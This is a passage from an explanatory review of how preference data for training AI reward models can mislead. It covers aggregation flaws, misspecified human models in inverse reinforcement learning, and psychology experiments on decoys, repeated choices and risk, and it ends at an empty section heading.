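The Borda count also discards the strength of people's preferences, because it effectively replaces each person's utility for an option with the option's rank in that person's own ordering. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from the information and 20% gain 20, including it raises average utility by 3.2 units, but responses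 that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so training removes it. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help here, though Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They also ran a simulation to check the theorem. Each option was a number a between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 had utility a for everyone, while options from 0.8 upward had utility 2a or 0 with equal probability. Average utility was a in both ranges, so the best option was a = 1. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count, which drops from about 0.9 to 0.45 at a = 0.8. By this measure, the best option, worth 1 on average, ranks the same as a safe option worth 0.45.

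Pooling is harmless if the differences between people act like noise that is independent between options and has the same distribution for every option, because the fitted rewards then rank the options by average utility. This assumption is plausible for moods and lapses of concentration, but less so for a topic like the Pell Grant, where opinions are much further apart than they are about punctuation.

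Real data can break the condition even when all annotators follow their instructions. In a dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged half of the response pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The harmlessness model scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases, and the helpfulness model in 52.4%. The combined model scored it higher in 25.1%, because its input did not indicate which standard applied.

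Anonymous comparisons don't reveal how the public is divided either. Suppose half of the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. But everyone's second choice, a natural compromise, is B in the first population and A in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, reports a general proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify such a mixture and that developers need rankings of at least three responses. Asking the same person about all three pairs would provide such a ranking.

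### Which wrong models are harmless

Xing, and Siththaranjan and colleagues, each analyse one departure from the standard model. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead ask which departures a method can tolerate. They consider an observer who watches someone act over time and infers rewards using a false model of how that person decides. The observer then uses these rewards to rank policies, which are rules for how to act in every situation. The false model is harmless in a strict sense if the inferred rewards rank all policies as the true rewards do, and in a weaker sense if they agree on which policies are best.

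If an observer assumes Boltzmann-rational choice, the strict standard allows only one mistake, a wrong value of β. The weaker standard allows any deviation from the Boltzmann formula, provided that in every situation the best actions are the most likely and every action has some chance of occurring. An observer who assumes that people always act optimally is allowed no mistakes at all, which is a good argument for assuming some noise.

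Skalse and Abate's result for the weaker standard does not cover Xing's example, where the best option is the most likely choice in every pair but the fit still ranks it second. Skalse and Abate assume that the false model can reproduce the behaviour exactly. It can in their setting, because some reward function matches any set of nonzero action probabilities. But no rewards match pairwise comparisons that fail the cycle test. Correct majorities are therefore less reassuring in preference data than in Skalse and Abate's setting.

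Their least encouraging result concerns patience. People give less weight to later rewards, and an observer has to assume how much less. Researchers usually choose this discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose someone halves the value of a reward for each step of delay. They will take 1 now over 1.5 on the next step, because the 1.5 is worth only 0.75 to them. An observer who assumes a reduction of 10% per step will conclude that the later reward is at most 1.11. A system that also discounts by 10% should wait for the 1.5, but it will take the 1 if it relies on the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models guarantees the best policy if the assumed discount rate is wrong, or if the observer is wrong about what actions lead to. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this to a wide class of other models.

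These theorems require exact agreement, so a slightly wrong policy fails their test just as a disastrous one does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that an adversary could construct tiny errors in the model of the person that cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

Relying on an exact formula such as Bradley–Terry is riskiest when nearly everyone makes the same choice, because a small error in the predicted probability then produces a large error in the inferred reward difference. Under Bradley–Terry, that difference equals the log-odds of the choice, which are 6.9 if 99.9% of people choose A and 9.2 if 99.99% do. The observer's prediction changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the inferred difference grows by 2.3, as much as it would if A's share rose from 50% to 91%.

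Hong and colleagues also show that the reward error is at most proportional to the model error if the likelihood is strongly log-concave. This condition means that the fit gets worse at some minimum rate as the rewards move away from their best-fitting values. The 99.9% case comes close to violating it, since rewards that differ by 2 fit almost equally well.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that nobody has shown the condition to hold in typical cases, and that the ordinary distance between two reward functions is a poor measure of error. That distance is small between rewards of 0.01 and −0.01, which lead to opposite actions, and large between rewards of 1 and 100, which lead to the same action. Their measure removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, including scale. It is 0 if two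 reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in exactly the opposite order. They conclude that even by this measure, very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the reward.

These results all concern guarantees, so they show that a bad outcome is possible for some person and some reward function, not that it is common. Simulations give a better idea of typical cases.

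### Simulated people with temptations and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) was an early attempt to model biases explicitly. Its simulated people walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. They may wrongly believe that a restaurant is open, and they may discount hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is a constant. If k is 1 per day, $100 today counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow as 55, so the person takes the $100. A month in advance, the two payments count as 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the larger one.

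A naive person does not foresee this change of mind. They set off for the vegetarian cafe but go into a donut shop on the way. A sophisticated person foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The program calculates the probability of each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, given the observed route.

In one test, the person ate twice at a donut shop and once, after taking the long route, at the vegetarian cafe. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe trip as noise.

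Evans and colleagues had no true preference to compare this with, so they asked 50 people to judge the same three trips, and 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the program, but a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the result is also consistent with an even split. Their other experiments offer better support. When 120 participants knew that the person was well informed and had chosen the cafe before, they gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. People seem to take biases into account when they infer what others want, but this doesn't show that their inferences are correct.

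### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Evans and colleagues had to specify each bias by hand. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a neural network could learn the bias from behaviour. They simulated twelve kinds of people moving around random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One kind planned perfectly. Five others each had one bias: short-sightedness, overconfidence, underconfidence, naive hyperbolic discounting or sophisticated hyperbolic discounting. The rest were noisy versions of these six.

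Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues then planned the best route for the inferred rewards and measured what percentage of the maximum true reward it earned. Since behaviour alone is compatible with any reward, the learning methods needed an extra assumption. One method was given the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations, learned from them how the person plans, and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. Another was given no rewards but started with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together.

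| Method | All twelve kinds of people | Perfect planner | Noisy planner without other bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann-rational planning | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network that learns planning from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Network that starts from optimal planning and adjusts | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
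| Network that starts from nothing and adjusts | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact calculation instead of a network, near-optimal planning assumed | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

On average, learning the bias worked better than making either standard assumption. But the network planned only approximately, and in many cases the resulting loss was larger than the gain from learning the bias. For naive people without noise, an exact calculation that ignored their bias earned 96.1%, compared with 91.1% for the better of the two learning methods. The exact calculation failed only when people were noisy, because it treated their mistakes as deliberate choices.

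Prediction is a poor test of inferred preferences. Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the grids and checked how often each method predicted the next step of the perfect planner. The network that started from optimal planning was right 63.6% of the time. The network that started from nothing was right 72.4% of the time, more often than any other method, but the rewards it inferred were nearly worthless. It had learned a combination of planner and rewards that reproduced the behaviour, much like the absurd combinations in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

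Shah and colleagues also assume that a person has the same bias in every task. They call this a strong assumption, since people may use different shortcuts for different kinds of problem. An annotator might check arithmetic carefully but judge essays by their first paragraph.

### The cost of the wrong model

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) separated how much a bias hurts when the observer knows about it from how much it hurts when the observer doesn't, two questions that earlier work had mixed together. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, each at many strengths, in 20 small random environments, each with 10 situations and two actions. The unknown reward had 64 possible values, and they calculated exactly what an observer should believe about it after watching 3, 15 or 30 steps.

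Their measure was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gives to the true reward, so lower is better. An observer who learns nothing and treats all 64 rewards as equally likely scores ln 64, or about 4.2.

When the observer knew the bias, it did little harm and often helped. Every kind of irrationality except a distorted perception of gains and losses made people's rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did, at one or more strengths. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, and the log loss was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for pure guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes swerved off the road to overtake, depending on how much they valued speed. The log loss then fell to 0.690, about what an observer would score after narrowing the four possibilities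 to two.

When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann-rational choice, with β at 10, the damage from the wrong model was much larger than the differences between the kinds of irrationality. The observer could end up worse off than if they had ignored the behaviour altogether. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they never notice a larger one further away, and the observer concludes that the small reward must be almost as good as the large one.

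An observer with only a rough model of the bias often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. This was true of an observer who knew the kind of irrationality but not its strength, and of one who confused two forms of short-sightedness, a steep discount rate and a limited planning horizon.

Chan and colleagues say they simulated people because experimenters can't assign a real person a bias or observe that person's true reward. Experimenters could ask participants what they want, but would then have to assume something about the biases in the answers, and a wrong assumption could go unnoticed. Simulation avoids these problems, but it shows only how much a bias would matter if people had it in the simulated form. Chan and colleagues simulated irrationality by changing one term at a time in the equation for optimal planning, whereas real people have a mixture of biases,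 some still undiscovered. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human behaviour and data generated from the standard models.

### Fitting β when the person is biased

A developer who doesn't know the true bias can still adjust β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal and colleagues tested how much this helps by comparing three observers of simulated people on a grid. The first set β to 1, the second estimated β from the person's behaviour, and the third knew the exact bias. To estimate β, they gave the simulated person four known goals and collected five pieces of feedback on each. They then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

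The simulated people were short-sighted, overly focused on the most intense moment of an experience, or too optimistic or pessimistic about uncertain outcomes. For demonstrations, fitting β reduced the loss from the first two biases but didn't help with optimism. The observer with a fitted β often did much worse than the one who knew the bias.

The fitted β stayed nearly the same across goals for short-sighted people, so a value estimated on known goals carried over to new ones, but it varied from goal to goal for optimists. At extreme levels of optimism or pessimism, all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally badly, while at extreme levels of short-sightedness they all explained it about equally well. A good fit with a stable β is therefore not enough to show that the inferred reward is right.

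Guessing β too low is safer than guessing it too high. Suppose a person picks the worse of two options, and their rewards differ by 1. At β = 1, the true rewards give this choice a probability of 27%, so one mistake is only weak evidence against those rewards. At β = 5, the probability is 0.7%, and the observer may reject the true rewards after a single mistake. If the person never makes mistakes, the true rewards remain among the best-fitting ones at any β, so a low value mainly makes the observer less confident.

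Ghosal and colleagues also gave seven real people goals to pursue on the grid. Fitting β helped with demonstrations, for which the researchers had made the controls slippery. It made no difference for comparisons, because participants answered those almost perfectly. Assigning goals lets researchers know the true reward, but it only works for tasks with a clear right answer. Someone told to prefer red squares, for example, has no reason to be swayed by flattery or a confident tone.

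A more recent simulation, in *ABC-Align* (2026), is closer to how developers train chatbots. It describes each answer by 20 random numbers and defines the true reward as a weighted sum of them, with random weights. An AI teacher labels pairs using slightly different weights, which are the true weights plus a random vector of length μ, the bias strength. The vector of true weights typically has a length of about 4.5, so a teacher with μ = 1 would disagree with the true ranking on about 7% of pairs, and one with μ = 4.5 on about 25%. The simulated human labels are also noisy. *ABC-Align* describes roughly 30% of pairs as ambiguous, but its settings imply that noise reverses only about 2.5% of labels, so even a mild bias in the teacher does more damage than the noise. A reward model could fit the teacher's labels perfectly at any value of μ, because the bias in an answer's score doesn't depend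 on which answer it is compared with, and the labels therefore pass the cycle test. The error can be detected only because the simulation also records the true weights.

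## Laboratory experiments on menus, errors and mistakes

Psychologists and economists who study real people cannot look up what those people want, as the designers of a simulation can. So they change something that should not affect the choices of a person with settled preferences, and see whether the choices change. They may add an option that almost nobody picks, ask the same question twice, remove the risk from a gamble or point out that two answers conflict. The change they make determines which explanations a result can rule out and what they have to assume about which choice reflects the person's true preference.

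### Near-identical options

In a 1960 review, the economist Gérard Debreu criticized Luce's axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. He imagined someone choosing among a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. This listener picks Debussy over either Beethoven recording 60% of the time and has no preference between the conductors. Luce's axiom keeps the odds at 3 to 2 for Debussy against each Beethoven recording, whatever else is on offer, so adding the second Beethoven recording cuts Debussy's share from 60% to 3/7, or 43%, and makes the listener more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy. McFadden's example of red and blue buses followed in 1974, as Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues recount in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*.

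More generally, a new option tends to take most of its share from the options it resembles. This pattern is called the similarity effect. In the explanation Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, a person picks one feature at random, with a higher chance for more important features, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. Suppose a traveller cares only about colour, and red and blue matter equally. Half the time the traveller picks blue and takes the blue bus. The other half of the time the traveller picks red, so both red buses remain and split the other 50%. The blue bus keeps half the riders however many red buses the company adds.

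A random utility model can produce the same shares. It leads to the Bradley–Terry formula only if each option's utility fluctuates independently, but the utilities of two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony both rise when the listener is in the mood for Beethoven. The nested logit model, a standard extension in economics, sorts options into groups whose members' utilities fluctuate together.

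Similarity matters even when only two options are on offer. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, give a formula for fluctuations that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ:

P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B)/(σ√(2(1 − ρ))))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A is better by half of σ, people choose it 64% of the time when the fluctuations are uncorrelated and 87% of the time when their correlation is 0.9. Fluctuations that A and its alternative share cancel out, so the few remaining differences decide the choice. Bakshi and colleagues find this pattern in votes between closely related chatbots.

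*Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) describes a 1992 experiment in which choices differed greatly from the Bradley–Terry model's predictions. Participants chose between pairs of gambles, each worth about 87 cents on average. Gamble A offered a 29% chance of $3, B a 5% chance of $17.50 and C a 9% chance of $9.70. Participants chose A over B 59% of the time and B over C 72% of the time. Under the model, the log-odds of these choices, 0.36 and 0.94, add up to 1.3, so participants should have chosen A over C 79% of the time. They did so 51% of the time, and the pattern was the same whether or not they played for real money.

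The usual explanation is that B and C have similar chances of winning, so people comparing them look mainly at the prizes, and $17.50 looks much better than $9.70. But differences between people would explain the percentages equally well. Suppose that of 100 people, 31 rank the gambles A, B, C; 28 rank them C, A, B; 20 rank them B, A, C; and 21 rank them B, C, A. Then 59 prefer A to B, 72 prefer B to C and 51 prefer A to C, without anyone being distracted by a similarity or making a mistake.

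Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by at least the larger of the two margins. People's choices often violate this rule. Rieskamp and colleagues report violations in 25% of possible triplets in a study of money gambles, 26% in one where the prizes were cigarettes, and 46% in one that asked people which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. Some of these violations are probably sampling error, since chance variation in the observed percentages can produce a violation by itself.

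### Decoys

A random utility model is more flexible than the Bradley–Terry model, but it still implies regularity, which means that adding an option to a menu can't raise the share of choices going to an option already on it. Whatever the person's mood, an option that is the best of three is also the best of any two of them that include it, so the person picks it from two at least as often as from three. The same holds for a crowd of people with different rankings, because the argument applies to each of them.

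Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, looked for choices that break this rule. They asked 153 business students to choose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, television sets and film, with each option described by two numbers. One six-pack cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy at $1.80 with a rating of 40. The decoy costs the same as the first beer and has a lower rating, so nobody has a reason to choose it over the first, but it is cheaper than the second.

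Decoys raised the share of the target, the option they were inferior to, by 9.2 percentage points on average, and regularity failed in 18 of 24 comparisons. Students hardly ever chose the decoys themselves. A decoy that was worse than the target on the target's weaker attribute, like the beer with a rating of 40, added 13 points, perhaps because it made the gap between 50 and 70 look smaller. A decoy with the target's quality and an intermediate price added only 4 points.

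Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. In this comparison the effect was much smaller, with the decoys raising the target's share from 53% to 56%. Leaving aside the few choices of a decoy, 109 answers differed between the two occasions. In 69 cases the student had picked the target with the decoy present and the competitor without it, and in the other 40 the student had done the opposite. Huber and colleagues attributed the smaller effect to students repeating their earlier choices. The 40 opposite changes show how often people change their answers for reasons unrelated to the decoy.

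This result, known as the attraction effect, is more informative than the similarity effect because neither random fluctuation in utilities nor stable disagreement between people can produce it. The menu must have changed how people judged the options. Random utility can still be a good description of choices from ordinary menus. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite an experiment in which 141 participants chose from every possible subset of a list of options, and the choices of only four participants gave strong evidence against random utility. Most of the evidence against it comes from menus that researchers designed to produce such evidence.

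### Options in the middle

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, suggested that people who can't decide between two options look for a reason they could defend. One such reason is that an option beats a decoy. Another is that it is a moderate choice, so people should choose an option more often when a new, more extreme option puts it in the middle (the compromise effect).

Simonson tested both effects on 372 students. When they chose between a $1.90 beer and a better, more expensive one, 31% chose the cheaper beer. That share rose to 43% when a third beer was inferior to the cheaper one, and fell to 19% when the third beer was inferior to the more expensive one. Options also had shares 17.5 percentage points higher on average when they were in the middle than when they were at an extreme. For example, 23% chose a $299 television when it was at an extreme, and 48% chose it when it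 was in the middle.

Davis-Stober and colleagues show that the compromise effect, unlike the attraction effect, is compatible with random utility. The two menus offered different alternatives to the $299 television. When a $503 set is no longer for sale, its buyers have to choose another, and a random utility model allows them to divide among the remaining sets in any proportion. But Simonson also ran a version that listed the extreme option as unavailable. Students compared a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours and had a 2% chance of corroding with one that lasted 14 hours and had a 4% chance. The 14-hour battery got 34% of the choices when the page also listed an unavailable 10-hour battery, and 60% when it listed an unavailable 16-hour one. The students could choose between the same two batteries in both cases, so a random utility model predicts no change.

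| Change to the menu | Result | Can fixed rankings that differ between people or occasions explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a near-copy of one option | The copy takes most of its share from its twin | Yes |
| Add a beer inferior to the $1.90 beer | The $1.90 beer rises from 31% to 43% | No |
| Replace a $503 television with a $146 one | The $299 television rises from 23% to 48% | Yes |
| Replace an unavailable 10-hour battery with an unavailable 16-hour one | The 14-hour battery rises from 34% to 60% | No |

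People could still infer something about the market from an unavailable option. If most batteries last 16 hours, a 12-hour battery is a poor one. Simonson tried to prevent such inferences by printing the range of values across all brands on the market next to each description, but students may have ignored it.

Expecting an audience also affected choices. Simonson told half of the students that the class would evaluate their decisions and that they might have to justify them, and promised the other half confidentiality. A brand's share was higher when the decoy was inferior to it than when the decoy was inferior to its rival, and this gap was about 17 points wider among students who expected to be evaluated. The compromise effect was nearly the same in both groups.

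These results don't show which choice is the true one. The $1.90 beer got 31%, 43% or 19%, depending on the menu, and at most one of those figures can be the share of people who would prefer it on full reflection. We can't assume it is the 31% just because that menu had no decoy, since a menu of two is also a context. According to the explanation based on reasons, a decoy breaks a tie for people who didn't know what they wanted, so some of them may have had no preference for the decoy to distort.

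### Decoys with real products

Nearly all the early experiments described products with numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) doubted that the attraction effect would survive when people could see or taste what they were choosing. They ran 38 studies with students, online panels and people at Fourth of July picnics.

In one study, participants tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, a powdered soft drink. Some also tasted a decoy, grape Kool-Aid at half strength. The decoy should have raised the normal grape drink's share, but that share fell from 53% to 39%. Other studies changed only how the options were presented. When the chances of winning a gamble appeared as numbers, a decoy raised the share of the riskier gamble from 21% to 37%. When a shaded wheel showed the same chances, the share went from 34% to 35%.

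| How people learned about the options | Tests | Significant attraction effects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
| Numbers plus a picture or a description | 5 | 2 |
| At least one quality seen, tasted, touched or described without numbers | 27 | 0 |

Many of these studies were small, so a single null result is weak evidence, but together the results are more informative. The smallest of the 19 studies of realistic products had 68 participants, and a study of that size would detect a 9-point effect only about one time in nine. Even if every study had been that small, the chance of detecting the effect at least once would be about 96% if it were 9 points in all 27 tests. The effect is probably much weaker for real products, although the studies could have missed a gain of 2 or 3 points.

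Frederick and colleagues also repeated some well-known demonstrations. In an earlier study of 59 business students, adding a print-only magazine subscription at the same price as a print-and-web one had raised the share who chose print-and-web from 43% to 72%. When Frederick and colleagues repeated the study with about 2,000 people online, the share fell from 25% to 21%. This comparison is hard to interpret because many of these people chose the print-only subscription, but the effect was also absent among 515 picnickers, who seldom chose it.

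Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, replied that such failures are unsurprising. A decoy has a small influence compared with people's opinions of the products, so its effect should disappear when people have strong tastes or don't notice that one option is inferior. Simonson maintained that the effect is common in properly designed studies and in real markets, particularly where price is one of the attributes. The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both would expect a diluted grape drink not to sway someone who loves cherry, because that person already has a clear preference.

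According to later work by Davis-Stober and colleagues, whether context effects appear, and sometimes their direction, depends on the spatial layout of the options, how concrete their attributes are, and how long people have to decide. For example, a table that makes it easy to compare prices across products can have a different effect from one that presents each product as a whole. Context effects are generally more robust when people have longer to decide, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they are careless mistakes. If a person's considered preference is what they would choose with enough time, that preference may still reflect a decoy's influence.

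### Asking again

People often give different answers when asked the same question again. Rieskamp and colleagues report that when participants choose a second time between gambles of similar average value, they change about 25% of their choices. John Hey had 53 people make the same hundred choices between gambles in each of five sessions, and paid them according to the outcomes of the gambles they chose. They changed 11% of their answers between the first and second sessions, and 9% between the fourth and fifth. Only one person gave identical answers across the last three sessions.

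The true-and-error model, which the psychologist Michael Birnbaum has developed and applied, uses repeated answers to separate mistakes from disagreement. Each person has one true preference that stays the same between sessions, and on each occasion picks the other option by mistake with probability e, independently of what happened before. If a fraction p of people truly prefer A, then

chose A twice = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
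chose B twice = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²
switched = 2e(1 − e)

Suppose 57% choose A twice, 25% choose B twice and 18% switch. Switching depends only on the error rate e, and 2e(1 − e) = 0.18 gives e = 0.1. If p is the share of people who truly prefer A, the share choosing A twice is 0.81p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.57, so p = 0.7. Thus 70% of people truly prefer A, but it gets 66% of the votes in any one session because mistakes move the count toward an even split.

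Birnbaum used the model to test whether people's preferences are circular. Someone who truly prefers A to B and B to C, and A to C, but errs on one choice in ten, will appear to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A about 8% of the time, and will show the opposite circle another 1% of the time. After a single round of questions, about one consistent person in eleven would therefore look irrational. Such a person would show the same circle in two rounds only 0.7% of the time, so a repeated circle is good evidence that the person's preferences really are circular. Birnbaum found very few people whose choices between gambles formed the circles that one prominent theory predicts.

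The answer of 70% depends on assuming that everyone errs equally often. The next table shows other explanations that fit the same three percentages exactly.

| Assumption | Prefer A | Prefer B | Indifferent | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone errs equally often | 70% | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| Only people who prefer A err | 76% | 24% | 0% | 14% |
| Only people who prefer B err | 54% | 46% | 0% | 26% |
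| Nobody errs, but indifferent people pick at random | 48% | 16% | 36% | 0% |

Most experiments force a choice, even when participants may be indifferent. Rieskamp and colleagues note that Hey's participants could not say they were indifferent, so some of their reversals may not have been inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues treat unstable answers from annotators as a sign that a person may have no preference to report.

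A third round would help only somewhat. The four accounts, in the order of the table, predict that 51%, 49%, 55% and 52.5% of people would choose A all three times. Telling the first account from the fourth would take thousands of participants. People who remember their earlier answers may also repeat a mistake to look consistent, and the model then counts the mistake as a true preference.

The model assumes that a person's consistent choices reflect their true preferences, so an annotator who always picks the longer answer would appear to make no errors and to truly prefer longer answers.

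### Noise that looks like a taste for risk

Noise can also look like bias. In *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, Bhatia and Loomes (2017) consider a person whose attitude to risk may vary from one occasion to the next, and who may also make errors when acting on it. They show that this person can seem consistently risk-seeking or risk-averse even if their underlying preference is only for the higher average payout.

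Suppose a person values x dollars at x^α, where α = 1 means indifference to risk. On half of all days α is 1.3 (risk-seeking), and on the other half it is 0.7 (risk-averse), so the average is 1. Each day the person chooses between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10, following the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1.

| Day | Value of the gamble | Value of $5 | Difference | Chance of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
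| Adventurous (α = 1.3) | 9.98 | 8.10 | 1.87 | 87% |
| Cautious (α = 0.7) | 2.51 | 3.09 | −0.58 | 36% |

Overall, the person gambles 61% of the time, although either kind of noise alone would make it 50%. With slips but a steady attitude of α = 1, both options would be worth 5, so the person would be equally likely to choose either. With a drifting attitude and no slips, the person would gamble on every adventurous day and never on cautious ones, which is again half the time. Together, the two kinds of noise favour the gamble because the options differ more in value on adventurous days, so slips are rarer then than on cautious days.

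The direction of the apparent bias depends on what causes the slips. If they depend on how many dollars the gamble is worth to the person that day, the differences are +$0.87 and −$1.28, and the same person gambles only 46% of the time. An economist going by the majority choice would call the person risk-averse under this assumption and risk-seeking under the other, even though the person's attitude to risk drifts in the same way under both.

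Repeating the question does not expose the illusion. If the attitude is drawn afresh each time, 38% of such people gamble twice, 15% take the $5 twice and 47% switch. The true-and-error model fits these figures perfectly if everyone truly prefers the gamble and errs 39% of the time. Bhatia and Loomes conclude that researchers cannot simply infer preferences from majority choices, and that models which omit either kind of noise can lead them to the wrong theory. Their argument shows that noise is a possible explanation for risk-taking, but not how much of the risk-taking in any particular experiment is due to noise.

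### Lotteries without the risk

Noise can look like an attitude to risk, and one way to test for this is to remove the risk and see whether the apparent attitude remains. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) does this by pairing lotteries with riskless versions called mirrors. A lottery consists of 100 boxes, some containing money, and pays the contents of one box drawn at random. Its mirror has the same boxes but pays the average amount per box. If ten boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, the lottery gives a 10% chance of $25 and the mirror gives $2.50 for certain.

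People typically pay more than the average payout for small chances of winning and less than the average payout for large ones. In prospect theory, the leading psychological theory of risky choice, this happens because people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Oprea found a similar and often equally strong pattern for mirrors, which involve no probabilities. Behaviour resembling loss aversion, a stronger reaction to losses than to equal gains, also appeared in mirrors where nobody could lose money. The people who misvalued mirrors most also tended to show the strongest anomalies with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what economists call risk preference consists of mistakes in valuing complicated objects.

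The main advantage of this design, which few other experiments on preferences share, is that the mirror has a known correct value. Anyone who wants more money should value the example mirror at $2.50, whatever their tastes. But a person may have good reasons to pay more or less than $2.50 for the lottery, so calling the lottery price a mistake requires the further assumption that the same process produced both prices.

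Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) challenged that assumption in a published comment, which reanalysed Oprea's data and argued that many participants had misunderstood the instructions. Those who answered the comprehension questions correctly valued mirrors close to their true worth, but still showed the familiar pattern with lotteries. Suppose people pay $5 on average for the example lottery. If 60% of them mistake the mirror for a lottery and pay $5, and the rest pay its true worth of $2.50, the average price of the mirror is $4. Complexity would then seem to account for most of the overpayment for the lottery, even though it accounts for none. The confused participants would also create a correlation between the two tasks, because they think they are pricing the same lottery twice.

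Carelessness alone could have a similar effect. If 20% of participants name a random price between $0 and $25 and the rest name the correct price, the average is $4.50 for the mirror worth $2.50 and $20.50 for the one worth $22.50. These averages resemble the overweighting of small probabilities and the underweighting of large ones. The median price would be correct in both cases, so it matters whether a researcher reports averages or medians.

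One can reasonably argue for keeping the confused participants in the sample. People who struggle with the instructions may also struggle with lotteries, both in the laboratory and outside it. Removing them leaves a group that finds this kind of task easy, which is the wrong group for studying mistakes caused by complexity. But if a participant thinks the mirror is a lottery, their price is not evidence of how people value a riskless object. An experiment in which nearly everyone demonstrably understood the payment rule and still mispriced the mirror would settle more than further analysis of the same answers.

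### Letting people correct themselves

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let participants decide what counts as an error. With money at stake, participants first selected the rules they wanted their decisions to follow. One was transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The experimenters also offered opposite rules, to check that participants were not agreeing to everything. Participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had selected, the experimenters showed them the conflict and let them change the choices, drop the rule or leave both as they were.

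Many participants wanted to follow the standard rules and changed their choices to fit them. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people who break the rules just have unusual preferences. In a shorter online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that mistakes were also related to response times and measures of cognitive ability.

The design assumes that the revised choice is closer to what the person wants than the original one. This is more plausible because people can drop the rule if they stand by their first answers. Still, a researcher who points out a contradiction puts some pressure on people to remove it, and a general rule can sound more attractive than it is.

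Consistency also doesn't identify which choice was wrong. Suppose someone has chosen A over B, B over C and C over A. Reversing any one of these choices satisfies transitivity, but reversing the first makes B the favourite, reversing the second makes it C, and reversing the third makes it A, so the person has to choose among the corrections on other grounds. A consistent bias, such as one toward longer answers, produces no contradictions for people to reconsider.

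## Studies of the people who label AI outputs

Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people their own choices and let them reconsider. A tougher test is to show people the opposite of what they chose and see whether they object. Researchers have tried this on people who compare chatbot answers. They have also studied how annotators respond when they see the same item twice, read a reworded request or answer hidden test questions.

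### Annotators who defend the answer they rejected

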